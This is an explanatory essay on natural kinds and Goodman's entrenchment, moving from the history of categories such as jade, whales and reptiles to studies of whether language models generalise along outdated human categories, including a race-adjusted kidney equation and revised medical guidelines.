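Philosophers also disagree about whether scientists discover or choose the boundaries of a kind. On a view that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam made popular, a word such as "water" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the samples that people first named, and scientists discover what that nature is. LaPorte (2004) rejects this view in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, arguing that the facts scientists discover about the samples often don't settle what else the word applies to, and that scientists then decide by refining its meaning.

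Jade is one of LaPorte's main examples. Putnam had assumed that Chinese speakers always applied their word for jade to both nephrite and jadeite without noticing a difference. As Neil Levy explains in a 2004 review of the book, LaPorte replies that the word had applied only to nephrite for thousands of years. Craftsmen who knew nephrite well saw at once that jadeite was a different stone, and after a period of debate they extended the word to it anyway. They would have been just as correct to refuse. People also extended "topaz" from yellow stones to blue ones with the same structure, but they kept "ruby" for red stones even though stones of other colours share that structure.

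Levy is not convinced, because if Chinese speakers marked the difference when it mattered to them, their use of one word for both stones may mean no more than English speakers calling koalas "bears". Barnes's evidence that the word already covered many ornamental stones raises another difficulty, since including one more would have extended it only slightly. But she also reports Wen Guang's complaint that *yu* once meant only tremolite, nephrite's usual mineral, and had since broadened until it was meaningless.

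Ian Hacking traces the history in *The contingencies of ambiguity* (2007), and the part that Hughes and colleagues draw on is largely a series of accidents. The Spanish remedy for the loins acquired a Latin name meaning "kidney stone", in the sense of a stone good for the kidneys. In 1758 the Swedish mineralogist Axel von Cronstedt shortened this name to "Nephrit", probably but not certainly with samples in front of him. It is hard to find a point at which anyone compared two minerals and decided whether "jade" should cover both, so calling the outcome a "decision" may suggest more deliberation than there was, at least in Europe.

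For entrenchment, though, the history of the word matters less than the history of the predictions made with it. Damour did discover that the two stones differ in composition, whatever people then chose to call them. Mineralogists stopped projecting composition and density across all jade, although jewellers and the public kept the name.

### Whales, Radiata and reptiles

A review of LaPorte's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews points out that such cases were not handled consistently. Experts persuaded the public that whales are not fish, but nobody campaigned against calling both minerals jade.

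Aristotle separated whales and dolphins from fish because they breathe air and suckle their young. Many Renaissance naturalists put them back among the fish. The Swedish naturalist Carl Linnaeus also classed them as fish in the first edition of his *Systema Naturae* in 1735. He moved them to the mammals in the tenth edition of 1758, a century before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*. Ordinary usage changed more slowly. In 1818 a New York jury found that whale oil was fish oil under a state inspection law, although a leading naturalist had testified that whales are not fish.

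LaPorte holds that "whales are mammals, not fish" became true by stipulation. But the facts limited the choice, and as Levy's summary makes clear, nobody could rightly have decided that whales were rodents. Tom Burke connects the case to Goodman's riddle, suggesting that science and common sense may contain subtler predicates like "grue". His examples are "whale", "fish" and "mammal" as loosely specified by people who relied on selected evidence. A sailor who has seen only the outside of a whale has good evidence that it has fins and a streamlined body, but he projects "fish" too far if he also predicts gills.

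Zoologists also gave up Radiata, the lowest of the four branches into which the French anatomist Georges Cuvier divided the animal kingdom in 1812. It held starfish, sea urchins, jellyfish and corals, along with parasitic worms and microscopic animals, many of which are not radially symmetrical. In the 1840s the German zoologist Carl Theodor von Siebold removed the single-celled animals and the worms. His compatriot Rudolf Leuckart separated jellyfish and corals, whose single internal cavity also serves as a gut, from starfish and sea urchins, which have a separate gut. Louis Agassiz, a Swiss-born zoologist at Harvard, still defended a reduced Radiata in the 1850s. Later work on embryos showed that starfish are more closely related to vertebrates than to jellyfish, but Radiata had lost most of its supporters before Darwin gave anyone a reason to classify by descent.

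Reptiles differ because the objection to them as a group does come from descent. In the 1860s Thomas Henry Huxley grouped birds with reptiles on anatomical grounds, yet most zoologists kept them as separate classes for another century. The German entomologist Willi Hennig set out a method in 1950, now called cladistics, in which a group must consist of an ancestor and all of its descendants. Crocodiles share a more recent ancestor with birds than with lizards, so a group that includes crocodiles and lizards but not birds leaves out some descendants of their common ancestor. Biologists who follow the method either count birds as reptiles or stop using "reptile" as the name of a formal group.

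The traditional category of reptiles had not failed as Radiata had. Someone who knows only that an animal is a reptile in the traditional sense can still predict that it has scales and takes most of its heat from its surroundings. The category is less useful for predicting the structure of the heart, which has four chambers in crocodiles and birds but three in lizards. The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that the public would gain anything from learning to call birds dinosaurs, since people's reasons for telling animals apart seldom concern ancestry. He adds that cladistics itself is hard to apply to single-celled organisms, which pass genes between lineages and so may not form a tree with clean branches.

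Many older groups survived all this. The six classes into which Linnaeus divided animals in 1758 and Cuvier's four branches make a convenient tally:

| Older group | What became of it |
|---|---|
| Mammals (Linnaeus) | Survives |
| Birds (Linnaeus) | Survives, now as a branch within the reptiles |
| Insects, including spiders and crabs (Linnaeus) | Survives almost unchanged as the arthropods; zoologists narrowed the word "insect" before Darwin |
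| Amphibia, including reptiles and some fish (Linnaeus) | Split before Darwin |
| Fish (Linnaeus) | Not a formal group in cladistics, because land vertebrates descend from fish |
| Worms, including molluscs and corals (Linnaeus) | Broken up, largely before Darwin |
| Vertebrates (Cuvier) | Survives |
| Molluscs (Cuvier) | Survives, without barnacles, which zoologists removed in the 1830s, or sea squirts, which they removed after 1859 |
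| Articulata, or arthropods with segmented worms (Cuvier) | Broken up for good in the 1990s, mainly on evidence from genes |
| Radiata (Cuvier) | Broken up in the 1840s |

Five of the ten survive in recognisable form. Smaller groups have often done better. Biologists still use Linnaeus's orders for butterflies and moths, for two-winged flies, and for bees, wasps and ants, with few changes. Darwin's explanation was that naturalists looking for resemblances had been tracing descent without knowing it. Long use was therefore some evidence that a group was sound but, judging by this small tally, far from a guarantee.

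### How a predicate could lose its record

Goodman knew that definitions change. In the third chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*, he remarks that we accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales, against common usage, because it is convenient or useful to theory. But he makes this remark while explaining how definitions and established usage adjust to each other. When he measures entrenchment in the next chapter, he uses neither convenience nor theoretical value.

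A counterexample rules out a hypothesis but does not reduce the entrenchment of its predicate, as with Newton's formula for momentum. If whales count as fish, one dissected whale refutes "all fish breathe with gills", but "fish" keeps all its past projections. Goodman says that a projected hypothesis need not be true or even reasonable, so a false prediction adds as much to a predicate's entrenchment as a true one. By this measure, "jade" lost no entrenchment when mineralogists gave it up.

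A predicate can still become less entrenched relative to others, and only relative entrenchment matters. "Jadeite," for example, has gained projections every year since 1863. But it gains them only because mineralogists already prefer it, so something other than entrenchment must explain their preference. The old projections also remain in print, so anyone who estimated entrenchment from a large library would still count sentences about the habits of spouting fish long after zoologists had stopped writing them.

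Taken strictly, Goodman's theory puts a corrected category at a disadvantage just when zoologists adopt it, because a word loses its record of past projections when it comes to refer to a different class. When Linnaeus took whales out of the fish, "fish" came to refer to a smaller class. If earlier naturalists had been projecting the larger class, the revised predicate started with almost no record, while the class that includes whales kept its centuries of projections and lacked only a convenient name.

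Goodman's parent predicates and overhypotheses soften this. "Jadeite" could inherit some entrenchment at once from "mineral of a single composition", a familiar sort of class. After Damour's analyses, "jade" could no longer inherit entrenchment from that source, though it would keep what it had earned through use. Chemists also had good evidence for the overhypothesis that minerals of different composition usually differ in density, which would make any new claim that all jade has a particular density less projectible. This is the closest Goodman's theory comes to retiring a kind, and it is useful because it correctly counts against the density claim without ruling out the carver's predictions. But it works on one hypothesis at a time and doesn't change the record of past projections of "jade".

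A more direct repair would be to subtract failed projections from a predicate's record. The record would have to be kept separately for each sort of property, because "jade" has an excellent record for toughness but a poor one for density, and "fish", in the sense that includes whales, did well for body shape but badly for breathing. Even then, the record could not replace entrenchment altogether, because past success does not distinguish "green" from "grue".

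## The view that science corrects the categories it inherits

People start making predictions with groupings that are inborn or that they picked up as children, and scientists later change many of them. Several philosophers have made this central to an account of induction that differs from both Goodman's and his critics'. On their view, an inherited category doesn't have to be the right one, as long as it is good enough to start with and inquiry can improve on it.

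### Quine on similarity before and after science

Quine set out this view in his 1969 essay "Natural Kinds". He held that a projectible predicate is true of all and only the things of a kind, and that things of a kind are similar. He could define neither "kind" nor "similarity" precisely, but he thought nobody could learn anything without an inborn sense of similarity. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. If all figures seemed equally similar to the animal, it could not apply what it had learned to any new one.

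Quine thought that colour matters very little in the universe at large, although it counts for a lot in our inborn sense of similarity. Khalidi explains in *Naturalizing Kinds* that Quine expected people to discover that many of their early similarities were superficial and to replace them with others drawn from science. In a passage quoted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine compares the world that science describes to a machine. By this later standard, two things are more alike the more easily one could take the other's place in the machine.

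He then argued that a mature science can do without a vague, general notion of similarity. A chemist can compare two samples by matching their molecules. A biologist can say that one organism is closer to a second than to a third if it shares more gene variants with the second. These comparisons replace general similarity with counts of identical parts, and each belongs to one science.

Khalidi accepts that similarity might disappear but denies that kinds would disappear with it. A class that chemists define by its molecules is still a kind if it supports predictions and explanations. Bengoetxea (2005) also rejects Quine's conclusion, based on a less formal view of science. Counting identical parts also requires choosing which parts to count. Heavy water matches ordinary water if a chemist counts elements, but not if she counts isotopes.

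Quine explains how science can adopt new predicates and drop old ones, which Goodman's rule does not. His account of why the categories we start with should be any good is less convincing. Goodman had already objected that evolution could not have favoured "green" over "grue". Hatef (2024), in *Projectibility and Science*, adds that natural selection favours whatever helps creatures survive, which need not be what is true, and that human perception is suited to medium-sized objects, not to the microscopic structure that distinguishes many kinds. Quine could concede much of this, since he needs only starting categories that people can improve.

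### Causes that hold properties together

In his account, Quine says little about why some groupings support predictions and others don't. Richard Boyd and Hilary Kornblith answer that, in some groups, causes in the world make the properties occur together. As realists, they think science can discover such causes even when nobody can observe them directly.

Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, calls many of these groups homeostatic property clusters. A cluster consists of properties that often occur together and the mechanisms that cause them to do so. Biological species are his main example. Tigers share features of anatomy and behaviour because they interbreed, which spreads genes through the population. No single feature is essential, so a tiger without stripes is still a tiger. Some populations fall between two species because one species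 splits into two gradually. A definition that forced each population into one species or the other would hide this fact about evolution. Boyd contrasts "gene", which biologists have to define in a way that fits the world, with "fish fork", which people can define more or less as they like.

Kornblith uses such causes to explain why scientists often generalise from very few cases. He argues that if a population is uniform in some respect, one sample is as informative as a thousand, so a single piece of copper can show that copper conducts electricity. Hatef discusses Erwin Chargaff, who found that DNA contains as much adenine as thymine and as much cytosine as guanine. Chargaff proposed this rule for all DNA based on samples from only nine types of organism.

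Laplace's rule of succession would have made Chargaff much more cautious. After nine favourable cases it gives a probability of 10/11 that the next organism will fit, and only 1/11 that the next hundred will all fit. His confidence made sense only if DNA was a single kind of substance with some cause behind the equal amounts. James Watson and Francis Crick identified the cause in 1953. DNA normally has two strands, and each adenine on one pairs with a thymine on the other, and each cytosine with a guanine. Some viruses have single-stranded DNA, and in these Chargaff's rule fails. Kornblith's point therefore needs a condition. A small sample is enough only if the class is uniform in the relevant way, and the sample itself may not show whether it is.

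Boyd answers that scientists judge this from what they already know. In his view, a theory is projectible to the extent that it fits the best-confirmed background theories, including their claims about things nobody can observe. This helps with the relativistic formula for momentum, which Goodman's rule discarded, because Boyd would count the support from electromagnetism from the start, and the newness of "γmv" would not matter.

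But Newton's mechanics was also among the best-confirmed theories of 1900, so the background supported both formulas. Boyd accepts that people with different background theories will find different new theories plausible, even if their background theories agree on everything observable. Acceptance can therefore make a theory hard to displace, much as entrenchment does for a predicate. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that continents move, citing matching fossils and rocks on both sides of the Atlantic. Many geologists rejected the idea for decades, partly because no force in accepted physics seemed able to move a continent.

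### The worry about circularity

Hatef distinguishes three views of where a predicate might be entrenched: in language (Goodman), in human cognition (Quine) or in the structure of the world (realists). Researchers can study language and cognition directly. To find out which predicates match the structure of the world, philosophers usually turn to science. This looks circular, because scientists reason by induction, and Goodman's riddle shows that induction needs projectible predicates before it can begin. Hatef argues that Kornblith's point about small samples does not help, because it presupposes that the samples come from a natural kind.

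Hatef's own solution relies on philosophical arguments, from outside scientific method, that the kinds in our best theories are real. Scientists had to invent the concept of a quark, but quarks do not depend on anyone's thinking about them, whereas money would stop being money if nobody treated it as money. He adds that atoms and genes began as theoretical ideas and that scientists later built instruments to observe them.

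This solution is fragile, as Hatef partly acknowledges. A popular argument for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not roughly true. That is an inference to the best explanation, and if such inferences depend on induction, the reasoning is circular again. Even if the argument works, it supports scientific kinds only in general. A physicist in 1900 could not have used it to decide whether to trust "mv" or "γmv", since both come from science.

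Boyd holds that no principle of inductive inference is justified independently of experience, and that every judgment of projectibility is open to revision. On this view, people use rough categories to find better ones. Damour could discover that jade was two minerals only because people had already collected the stones under one name. This explains how a bad category can lead to its own replacement, but it does not answer the luck objection. Someone who began with "grue" could follow the same procedure, and no emerald he examined before 2050 would give him a reason to change his mind.

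### From how things look to how they work

Hatef is more persuasive about the direction in which scientific categories change. He collects psychological findings that suggest everyday similarity is a poor basis for science. People say that an ellipse is like a circle but not that a circle is like an ellipse, although a scientific measure of similarity should give the same answer in both directions. When similarity is measured by how often people confuse letters, C can be more similar to O than W is to itself.

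Expertise changes these judgments. Boster and Johnson found in 1989 that novices compared fish by their form, while experts also considered ecology. Medin and colleagues reported in 1997 that taxonomists sorted trees largely by their form, while landscape workers used groups such as street trees and weed trees. Chemists once relied heavily on colour to classify elements, but they now use atomic number, the number of protons in the nucleus. Atomic number places iodine in the same column as chlorine and bromine, which it resembles chemically. A table in strict order of weight would separate iodine from them, because tellurium atoms are heavier on average and would come after it.

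Hatef takes this as evidence that science moves towards the real divisions in nature. The tree study is weaker evidence than the periodic table. Landscape workers know a great deal about trees, and "street tree" may be the best category for someone who must decide what to plant beside a road. The fish experts kept form and added ecology to it. These studies show that people revise their judgments of similarity to suit what they want to predict, and only some of those revisions lead towards deeper causes.

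### Entrenchment as part of a larger adjustment

Goodman justified rules and accepted inferences by adjusting each to fit the other, which philosophers now call reflective equilibrium. Carvalho (2018), in *Goodman e o projeto de uma definição construtiva de "indução válida"*, argues that this gives entrenchment a permanent role. Goodman wanted to define "valid induction", and a definition has to preserve most of what people already count as valid. It can depart from usage for a good reason, as when "fish" was redefined to exclude whales. If psychologists discovered why people prefer to project "green", that could help with the adjustment. But Goodman thought that such a discovery would only explain how "green" became entrenched, and Carvalho agrees that it could not replace entrenchment.

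Carvalho also sees that a definition of valid induction that fits accepted practice may still fail to lead to true beliefs, so this defence leaves Goodman with no answer to someone who asks whether the practice is reliable. Carvalho looks to Quine's greater optimism for help with that question.

Reflective equilibrium can also count against Goodman's override rule. Accepted practice includes the inferences by which scientists introduced new predicates and gave up old ones. If those inferences are good inductions, a rule that excludes them does not fit the practice, and Goodman's own method requires him to amend the rule. The conservatism objection is then a reason to change the rule while keeping the method.

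### Choosing theories instead of predicates

In *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, Scorzato (2025) proposes replacing the entrenchment rule by identifying projectible sentences with what scientists call state-of-the-art models. These are the models that no other model beats. One model beats another if it is at least as accurate and at least as simple, and clearly better in one of these respects. He argues that entrenchment favors the wrong models, because an old model with many special corrections would have a better record than a new one that is simple and accurate.

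Simplicity was the idea that Goodman's argument had seemed to defeat, since a grue speaker finds the grue hypothesis simpler. Scorzato gives a more extreme case. Anyone can introduce a symbol, Ξ, to stand for everything that a theory requires to be zero, and then write the whole theory as Ξ = 0. His remedy is to let a theory be rewritten only in ways that preserve what people can measure, and how precisely. He defines the complexity C of a model M as

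C(M) = the minimum length of the assumptions of M′, over all M′ equivalent to M,

where equivalent models are logically interchangeable and also predict the same measurements with the same precision.

Scorzato adds that a single direct measurement gives one unbroken range of values. A thermometer may read 20 ± 1 °C, but no single reading means "either 20 ± 1 or 30 ± 1". Suppose a gemmologist examines a newly found emerald so close to the start of 2050 that she cannot tell from her clock whether midnight has passed. She measures a narrow range of greens. Described in terms of grue and bleen, the same result splits into two separate regions, grue before midnight and bleen after it. Scorzato concludes that she works out "grue" from a colour and a time, so a theory in terms of grue needs extra assumptions. A device that measured grue directly, with equal precision, would require new physics and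 a further measurable quantity.

This is a better answer to the luck objection than Goodman's, because people cannot change what they can measure just by adopting different words. But Scorzato offers his rule as a description of the choices scientists broadly agree on, and does not claim that simpler theories are more likely to be true.

Scorzato's rule gives a mixed result for momentum. If physicists have measured only slow bodies, "mv" and "γmv" are equally accurate and "mv" is shorter, so the rule discards the relativistic formula just as Goodman's does, though it favours "mv" for being simple rather than old. The comparison changes if it also covers electromagnetism, because a physicist who keeps "mv" then needs two sets of equations to relate moving observers, while relativity needs only one. Scorzato allows this wider comparison, since he counts the assumptions of neighbouring theories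 together when a scientist needs them all.

Old vocabulary still has some influence. Scorzato says that scientists estimate a theory's complexity from the formulations they already have in ordinary scientific language, because nobody can search through every possible formulation. A concept with an established name will look simpler in that language than one that takes a paragraph to explain. He also accepts that past theories determine which features people record. If a museum's catalogue lists only "jade, 300 grams", no later reader can tell from the entry which mineral the object is.

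Quine, Boyd and Scorzato answer the objection that new predicates cannot be accepted, because none of them judges a predicate by its record of use. They also explain why scientists retire old predicates. But their accounts require a reasoner to choose between theories, and an established theory can have an unfair advantage because it is already among the background assumptions or its language is familiar. Choosing between theories is still better than relying on entrenchment, because physicists can test a theory outside the range where it has succeeded and compare its assumptions with a rival's, whereas a predicate's record of past projections only grows.

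### What it takes to revise a category

These accounts work only for a reasoner who can revise her categories. To do that, she has to notice that a category fails, introduce a better one, and stop using the old one to make predictions.

A category can fail because predictions made with it turn out false, or because it supports hardly any predictions. Linnaeus classified plants by the number of stamens and pistils in their flowers, and Khalidi cites John Stuart Mill's complaint that plants with the same number seldom have much else in common. Someone who only looks for counterexamples will miss this second kind of failure, because no single plant refutes such a category.

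Stone's *On Scientific Method as a Method for Testing the Legitimacy of Concepts* makes a similar point about stars. Astronomers plot the brightness of stars against their colour. Most stars fall in a narrow band, the main sequence. A separate group, which astronomers say has left the main sequence, is redder than main-sequence stars of the same brightness. Astronomers pick these stars out on the plot by their redness, so no single star could refute the claim that they are red. But if the plot had shown no such pattern, astronomers would have had reason to doubt the category. A reasoner has to compare many cases in several respects to notice such a failure.

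People can notice that a category fails without having a better one to replace it. The jade collector who saw one white nephrite after another could lower her estimate for jade as a whole without ever considering that jade might be two minerals. Physicians knew for centuries that consumption took different courses in different patients, but they could define the disease by its cause only after Robert Koch identified the tuberculosis bacterium in 1882. They could then drop many old beliefs about the disease, including one Khalidi mentions, that vampires caused it.

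A reasoner can also have what it needs to form a better category and keep predicting with the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* gives phlogisticated air as an example of a kind that chemists eventually dropped. They had believed that burning things release a substance called phlogiston, and that air full of it puts out a flame. Joseph Priestley produced oxygen in 1774, but he described it as air without phlogiston and defended the old theory until he died in 1804.

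People can keep using a category's name after they stop using the category to make predictions. Khalidi points out that "the common cold" covers infections by many unrelated viruses, yet the term remains useful when doctors talk to patients. A doctor who uses the term has still corrected the category if she does not expect a drug that works against one of these viruses to work against the others. A language model may have learned both an old category and its correction from the same body of text, so whether it has adopted the correction depends on which one it uses to make predictions.

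## Do language models generalise along human categories, including mistaken ones?

Researchers can find out which categories a language model predicts with by borrowing a method from psychology called property induction. An experimenter tells people that robins have an unfamiliar property, such as sesamoid bones, and asks whether sparrows and whales have it too. Most people know nothing about sesamoid bones, so their answers depend on which animals they treat as alike. They extend the property to sparrows much more readily than to whales.

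### Robins, whales and invented words

Misra, Rayz and Ettinger (2022), in *A Property Induction Framework for Neural Language Models*, gave a version of this task to three early language models, BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT. They first trained each model to classify sentences such as "a cat has fur" as true or false. Then they adjusted its weights until it classified an invented fact, such as "a robin can dax", as true. Finally, they measured how probable the model rated the same claim about other animals. They ran 2,400 trials on each model, using the six largest groups from a list of 152 animals (mammals, birds, insects, fish, molluscs and reptiles). All three models extended the new property more strongly within a group than outside it, even when the animals outside the group were chosen because the model represented them as similar.

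Dolphins, whales, turtles, slugs, snails and hippos were a harder test because, in the researchers' data, each shares more properties with another group than with its own. A dolphin, for example, shares many properties with fish. Every model still favoured the animal's own group. This suggests that the models had learned zoologists' reclassification of whales as mammals and used it in their predictions, although the result is an average over all six animals and may not hold for whales alone.

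The test can show whether a model follows human groupings, but not whether those groupings are good. The researchers took their groups, including reptiles, from people's classifications, so a model that extended a property from turtles to lizards but not to birds would have scored well.

With real animals, it is also hard to know what a model has already read about them. Sobotka, Goliakova and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Taxonomies*, avoided this problem by making up all the words. They arranged eight invented things in a family tree, in which closer relatives shared more invented properties. They then continued pretraining models with 70 million to 7 billion weights on text in which about 2 to 4 per cent consisted of sentences stating these properties. One extra property appeared with only one of the eight things. For that thing's closest relative, the models came to give this property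 a higher probability than comparable properties of more distant things. When the researchers left out the shared properties, the difference disappeared.

The text in this experiment never named the groups or made predictions about them. The models inferred the groups from shared properties, which is closer to Boyd's property clusters than to Goodman's entrenchment. So a model won't necessarily learn a category just because people have often used it to make predictions. It is more likely to learn a category if writers describe its members as alike. Writers on carving describe nephrite and jadeite as alike, since both are tough, prized and often green, but writers on mineralogy describe them as different.

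Sobotka and colleagues also produced a small-scale case of the effect that the conservatism objection predicts. They trained models on one grouping and then on a second that sorted the same names differently. The models gradually lost the first grouping, but they learned the second less well than models that had never been trained on the first. The old grouping therefore hindered its replacement, as entrenchment would. Unlike a predicate's record in Goodman's theory, though, the old grouping faded once the training text stopped supporting it. A few examples in the prompt were also enough to make a model generalise along a different grouping from the one in its weights.

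These groupings were tiny and had no exceptions, unlike those in real text. Larger models trained on the same amount of text also generalised along the groups less strongly than small ones, perhaps because they could memorise each fact separately. So it is uncertain how much an old grouping would slow down a model as large as those companies now sell.

### Where models and people diverge

Language models match human categories best when the categories are broad. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) compared the representations of concepts inside Meta's Llama 3 70B with the categories, such as animals or tools, that people assign to everyday objects. The model's representations matched those categories more clearly than older word representations did.

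Models agree less with people about differences within a category. People regard robins as more typical birds than penguins, and they generalise more confidently to all birds from a robin than from a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) found that models separate broad categories well but correlate only modestly with human ratings of typicality, and that larger models do little better. Misra's earlier doctoral dissertation, *On Semantic Cognition, Inductive Generalization, and Language Models*, found positive but modest correlations in 19 models, including when they extended a property from one member to the whole category. Misra also tested 31 models on giving familiar properties to new concepts. They could do this in simple settings, but not reliably, and he suspected they were relying on shallow cues.

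*How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), a study in Italian, tested whether models could pick out the example of a category that comes to people's minds most readily. The models did worse when people only slightly preferred one example over another.

Models also respond to the wording of a generalisation much as people do. *Bears, all bears, and some bears* screened ten models that accept both images and text. Two clearly passed preliminary tests of recognising objects and understanding "all" and "some". Both were most likely to attribute a new property to a particular bear after reading that all bears have it, less likely after "bears have it", and least likely after "some bears have it". Four-year-old children and adults show the same order. But *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?* (2026), a study of bare generalisations like "bears have it", cautions against treating such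 agreement between models and people as evidence that they reason in the same way.

A model could therefore learn a mistaken broad category, such as jade as a single mineral, without learning which members people consider typical. It would then make the same kind of mistake as people, but perhaps about different stones or with a different level of confidence.

### Reptiles and kidneys

The nearest thing to a test of a retired kind is in *How Finely Can Vision-Language Models See Biology?*, where Rayeed, Ma and colleagues (2026) asked models to name the phylum, class and lower ranks of organisms in photographs. The editors of their reference database had replaced the class Reptilia with four smaller classes. Rayeed and colleagues scored each answer twice, once strictly and once accepting superseded names. Across 18 general models and two versions of a specialist one, accuracy at the rank of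 class rose from 57.8 to 65.8 per cent when old names counted. For reptiles, accuracy over all the ranks rose from 32.3 to 42.2 per cent, by far the largest gain for any group. At family level and below, where the editors had changed few names, the two scores hardly differed.

The models were clearly still using the old name, but this shows only that they inherited the vocabulary. "Reptile" remains an ordinary English word, and Rayeed and colleagues treat the gap as a sign of how old the training data is, not as a failure to identify the animal. To show that a model uses the old class to make predictions, a researcher would have to tell it something new about crocodiles, such as a fact about their hearts, and see whether it extended this more readily to lizards than to birds.

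In one medical case, models did predict with a discarded grouping. Doctors estimate how fast a patient's kidneys filter blood from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used 2009 equation also multiplied the estimate by 1.159 if the patient was Black. According to *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction*, critics objected that this adjustment had no biological basis and risked perpetuating disparities in care, and in 2021 a working group led by two American kidney organisations recommended an equation without race. The change affects who counts as ill. In American survey data analysed in *Disparities in chronic kidney disease burden estimates*, the new equation raised the estimated share of Black people with low kidney function from 6.8 to 9.7 per cent.

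Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, described 20,000 simulated patients to language models and asked for an estimate of each one's kidney function. They calculated from the answers how much each model had adjusted for race, rather than asking the models about the old equation. The last column below applies each model's multiplier to a Black patient whose estimate would be 55 if the patient were White. Doctors usually treat a figure under 60 as low.

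| Source of the estimate | Multiplier for Black patients | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 64 |
| 2021 equation | none | 55 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 55 |

GPT-4 almost exactly reproduced the adjustment that the kidney specialists had dropped, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a larger one. Either adjustment would have moved this patient out of the range that prompts concern. Gemini 1.5 Pro hardly adjusted at all, so a model that learns from modern text does not have to repeat the mistake. Han and colleagues tested no models newer than these three, which date from 2023 or 2024.

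Researchers have tested somewhat newer models on pain. Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, describe an experiment in which half of the White trainee doctors believed false claims about differences between Black and White bodies. Those trainees also judged a Black patient's pain to be milder. Models could learn this bias from text. An earlier study that Young and Matthews cite found that GPT-2 and GPT-3, which had little of the later training that turns a model into an assistant, treated groups of patients differently.

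Young and Matthews gave 17 newer models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, identical cases in which only the patient's race and sex varied. Some versions stated the patient's race and sex, while others gave only a name, in case the models responded more cautiously to explicit labels. None of the 1,386 comparisons in their main panel of models showed a statistically significant difference after correction for the number of tests. For pain ratings, they could rule out a difference of one point or more on a ten-point scale. Their results for opioids were less precise, and in their smaller first study they could not rule out a gap of about 20 percentage points.

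The newer models may still associate race with illness in ways that these cases would not reveal. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)*, Xing and Gouliev (2026) asked five models to invent patients with various diseases. In every model, the racial mix of the patients differed from the real American figures, though GPT-4.1 came closest.

### Essentialism about social groups

Psychologists use "essentialism" for the belief that members of a group share some inner nature that makes them alike. Language models could plausibly inherit this error, because people often express it in bare generalisations about a nationality or a sex, and models readily extend such generalisations.

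There is no direct evidence on whether language models generalise along human categories, including mistaken ones. In *LLMs Reproduce Stereotypes of Sexual and Gender Minorities*, Ostrow and Lopez (2025) asked people and models survey questions about social perceptions. Both gave more negative stereotypes of sexual and gender minorities, and the models also produced stereotyped characters in stories they were asked to write. But a model can repeat a stereotype because it is common in fiction, without treating the group as a kind that supports new predictions.

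A property induction test could separate the two. A researcher could tell a model that one person has an invented trait, measure how strongly the model extends the trait to others of the same nationality, and compare that with how strongly it extends an invented trait from one robin to another. No published study seems to have done this.

### The reply that text contains corrections too

The strongest reply to worries about inherited error is that modern text also records how people corrected their mistakes. An encyclopaedia entry on jade explains that the name covers two minerals. A model trained on it can learn both that people treated jade as one kind when making predictions and that mineralogists stopped doing so. Goodman's measure of entrenchment counts only the first fact, but both help a network predict text, because catalogues say "jade" and geology papers distinguish nephrite from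 jadeite.

The whale result supports this reply, because the models seem to have used the correction in new predictions. But Linnaeus made that correction more than 250 years ago, and children's books repeat it. Many other corrections are recent or known mainly to specialists.

Researchers can use revised clinical guidelines to test whether models follow recent corrections. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, wrote 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that medical organisations had revised. Each question offered the current recommendation, an outdated one, two wrong answers and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71 per cent of the time and the outdated one 15 per cent. Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, chose the current one 55 per cent of the time and the outdated one 25 per cent.

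The researchers then asked models what the guideline had recommended in an earlier year. Accuracy fell to between a quarter and just over half of what it was for current recommendations. If models recalled advice better the longer it had been in use, they should have done better on the old recommendations.

Another of their results fits entrenchment better. Models were less accurate on more recently revised guidelines, and accuracy fell gradually instead of dropping at the training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in the training text, while older guidance has had more time to be cited. If so, a correction can reach the model, but only as writers repeat it, so it has to build up its own record. Models trained only on text from before a correction could help show how much difference the correction makes.

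An earlier test was less encouraging. In *Facts Fade Fast*, Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) collected 512 medical questions on which systematic reviews had changed the consensus answer, and found that all eight models they tested relied on outdated knowledge. The two findings are compatible, since a model may give the new answer most of the time and still give the old one often enough to matter. But both studies concern medical advice, and a new dose or age limit changes what doctors recommend without changing how they classify the disease. The studies are therefore only indirect evidence of whether a model would stop making predictions from a kind that has been abandoned.

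### Stating a correction and applying it

Models do well when an exam question names the topic and asks for the right answer. AIMS's *MedHELM RaceBasedMed* describes a 167-item test in which a model must detect whether a medical answer relies on harmful race-based reasoning. AIMS lists the test as saturated, meaning that models now score too well for it to distinguish them. In ordinary use, nobody mentions the correction, and the model has to apply it while doing something else. Han and colleagues' kidney estimates required this, and two of the three models failed. The two tests used different sets of models, so they do not show that any one model could state the correction and fail to apply it.

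*How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?* (2025) comes closer, because it tested the same false claims in both ways. It collected questions that, like its title, take a popular misconception for granted. It also asked models directly, in 3,456 multiple-choice questions, whether the claims were true. It concluded that knowing that a claim is false is not enough, because a model must also examine a question's premise before answering. A model may say that 5G radiation is harmless when asked directly, and still help a worried user shield a bedroom from it.

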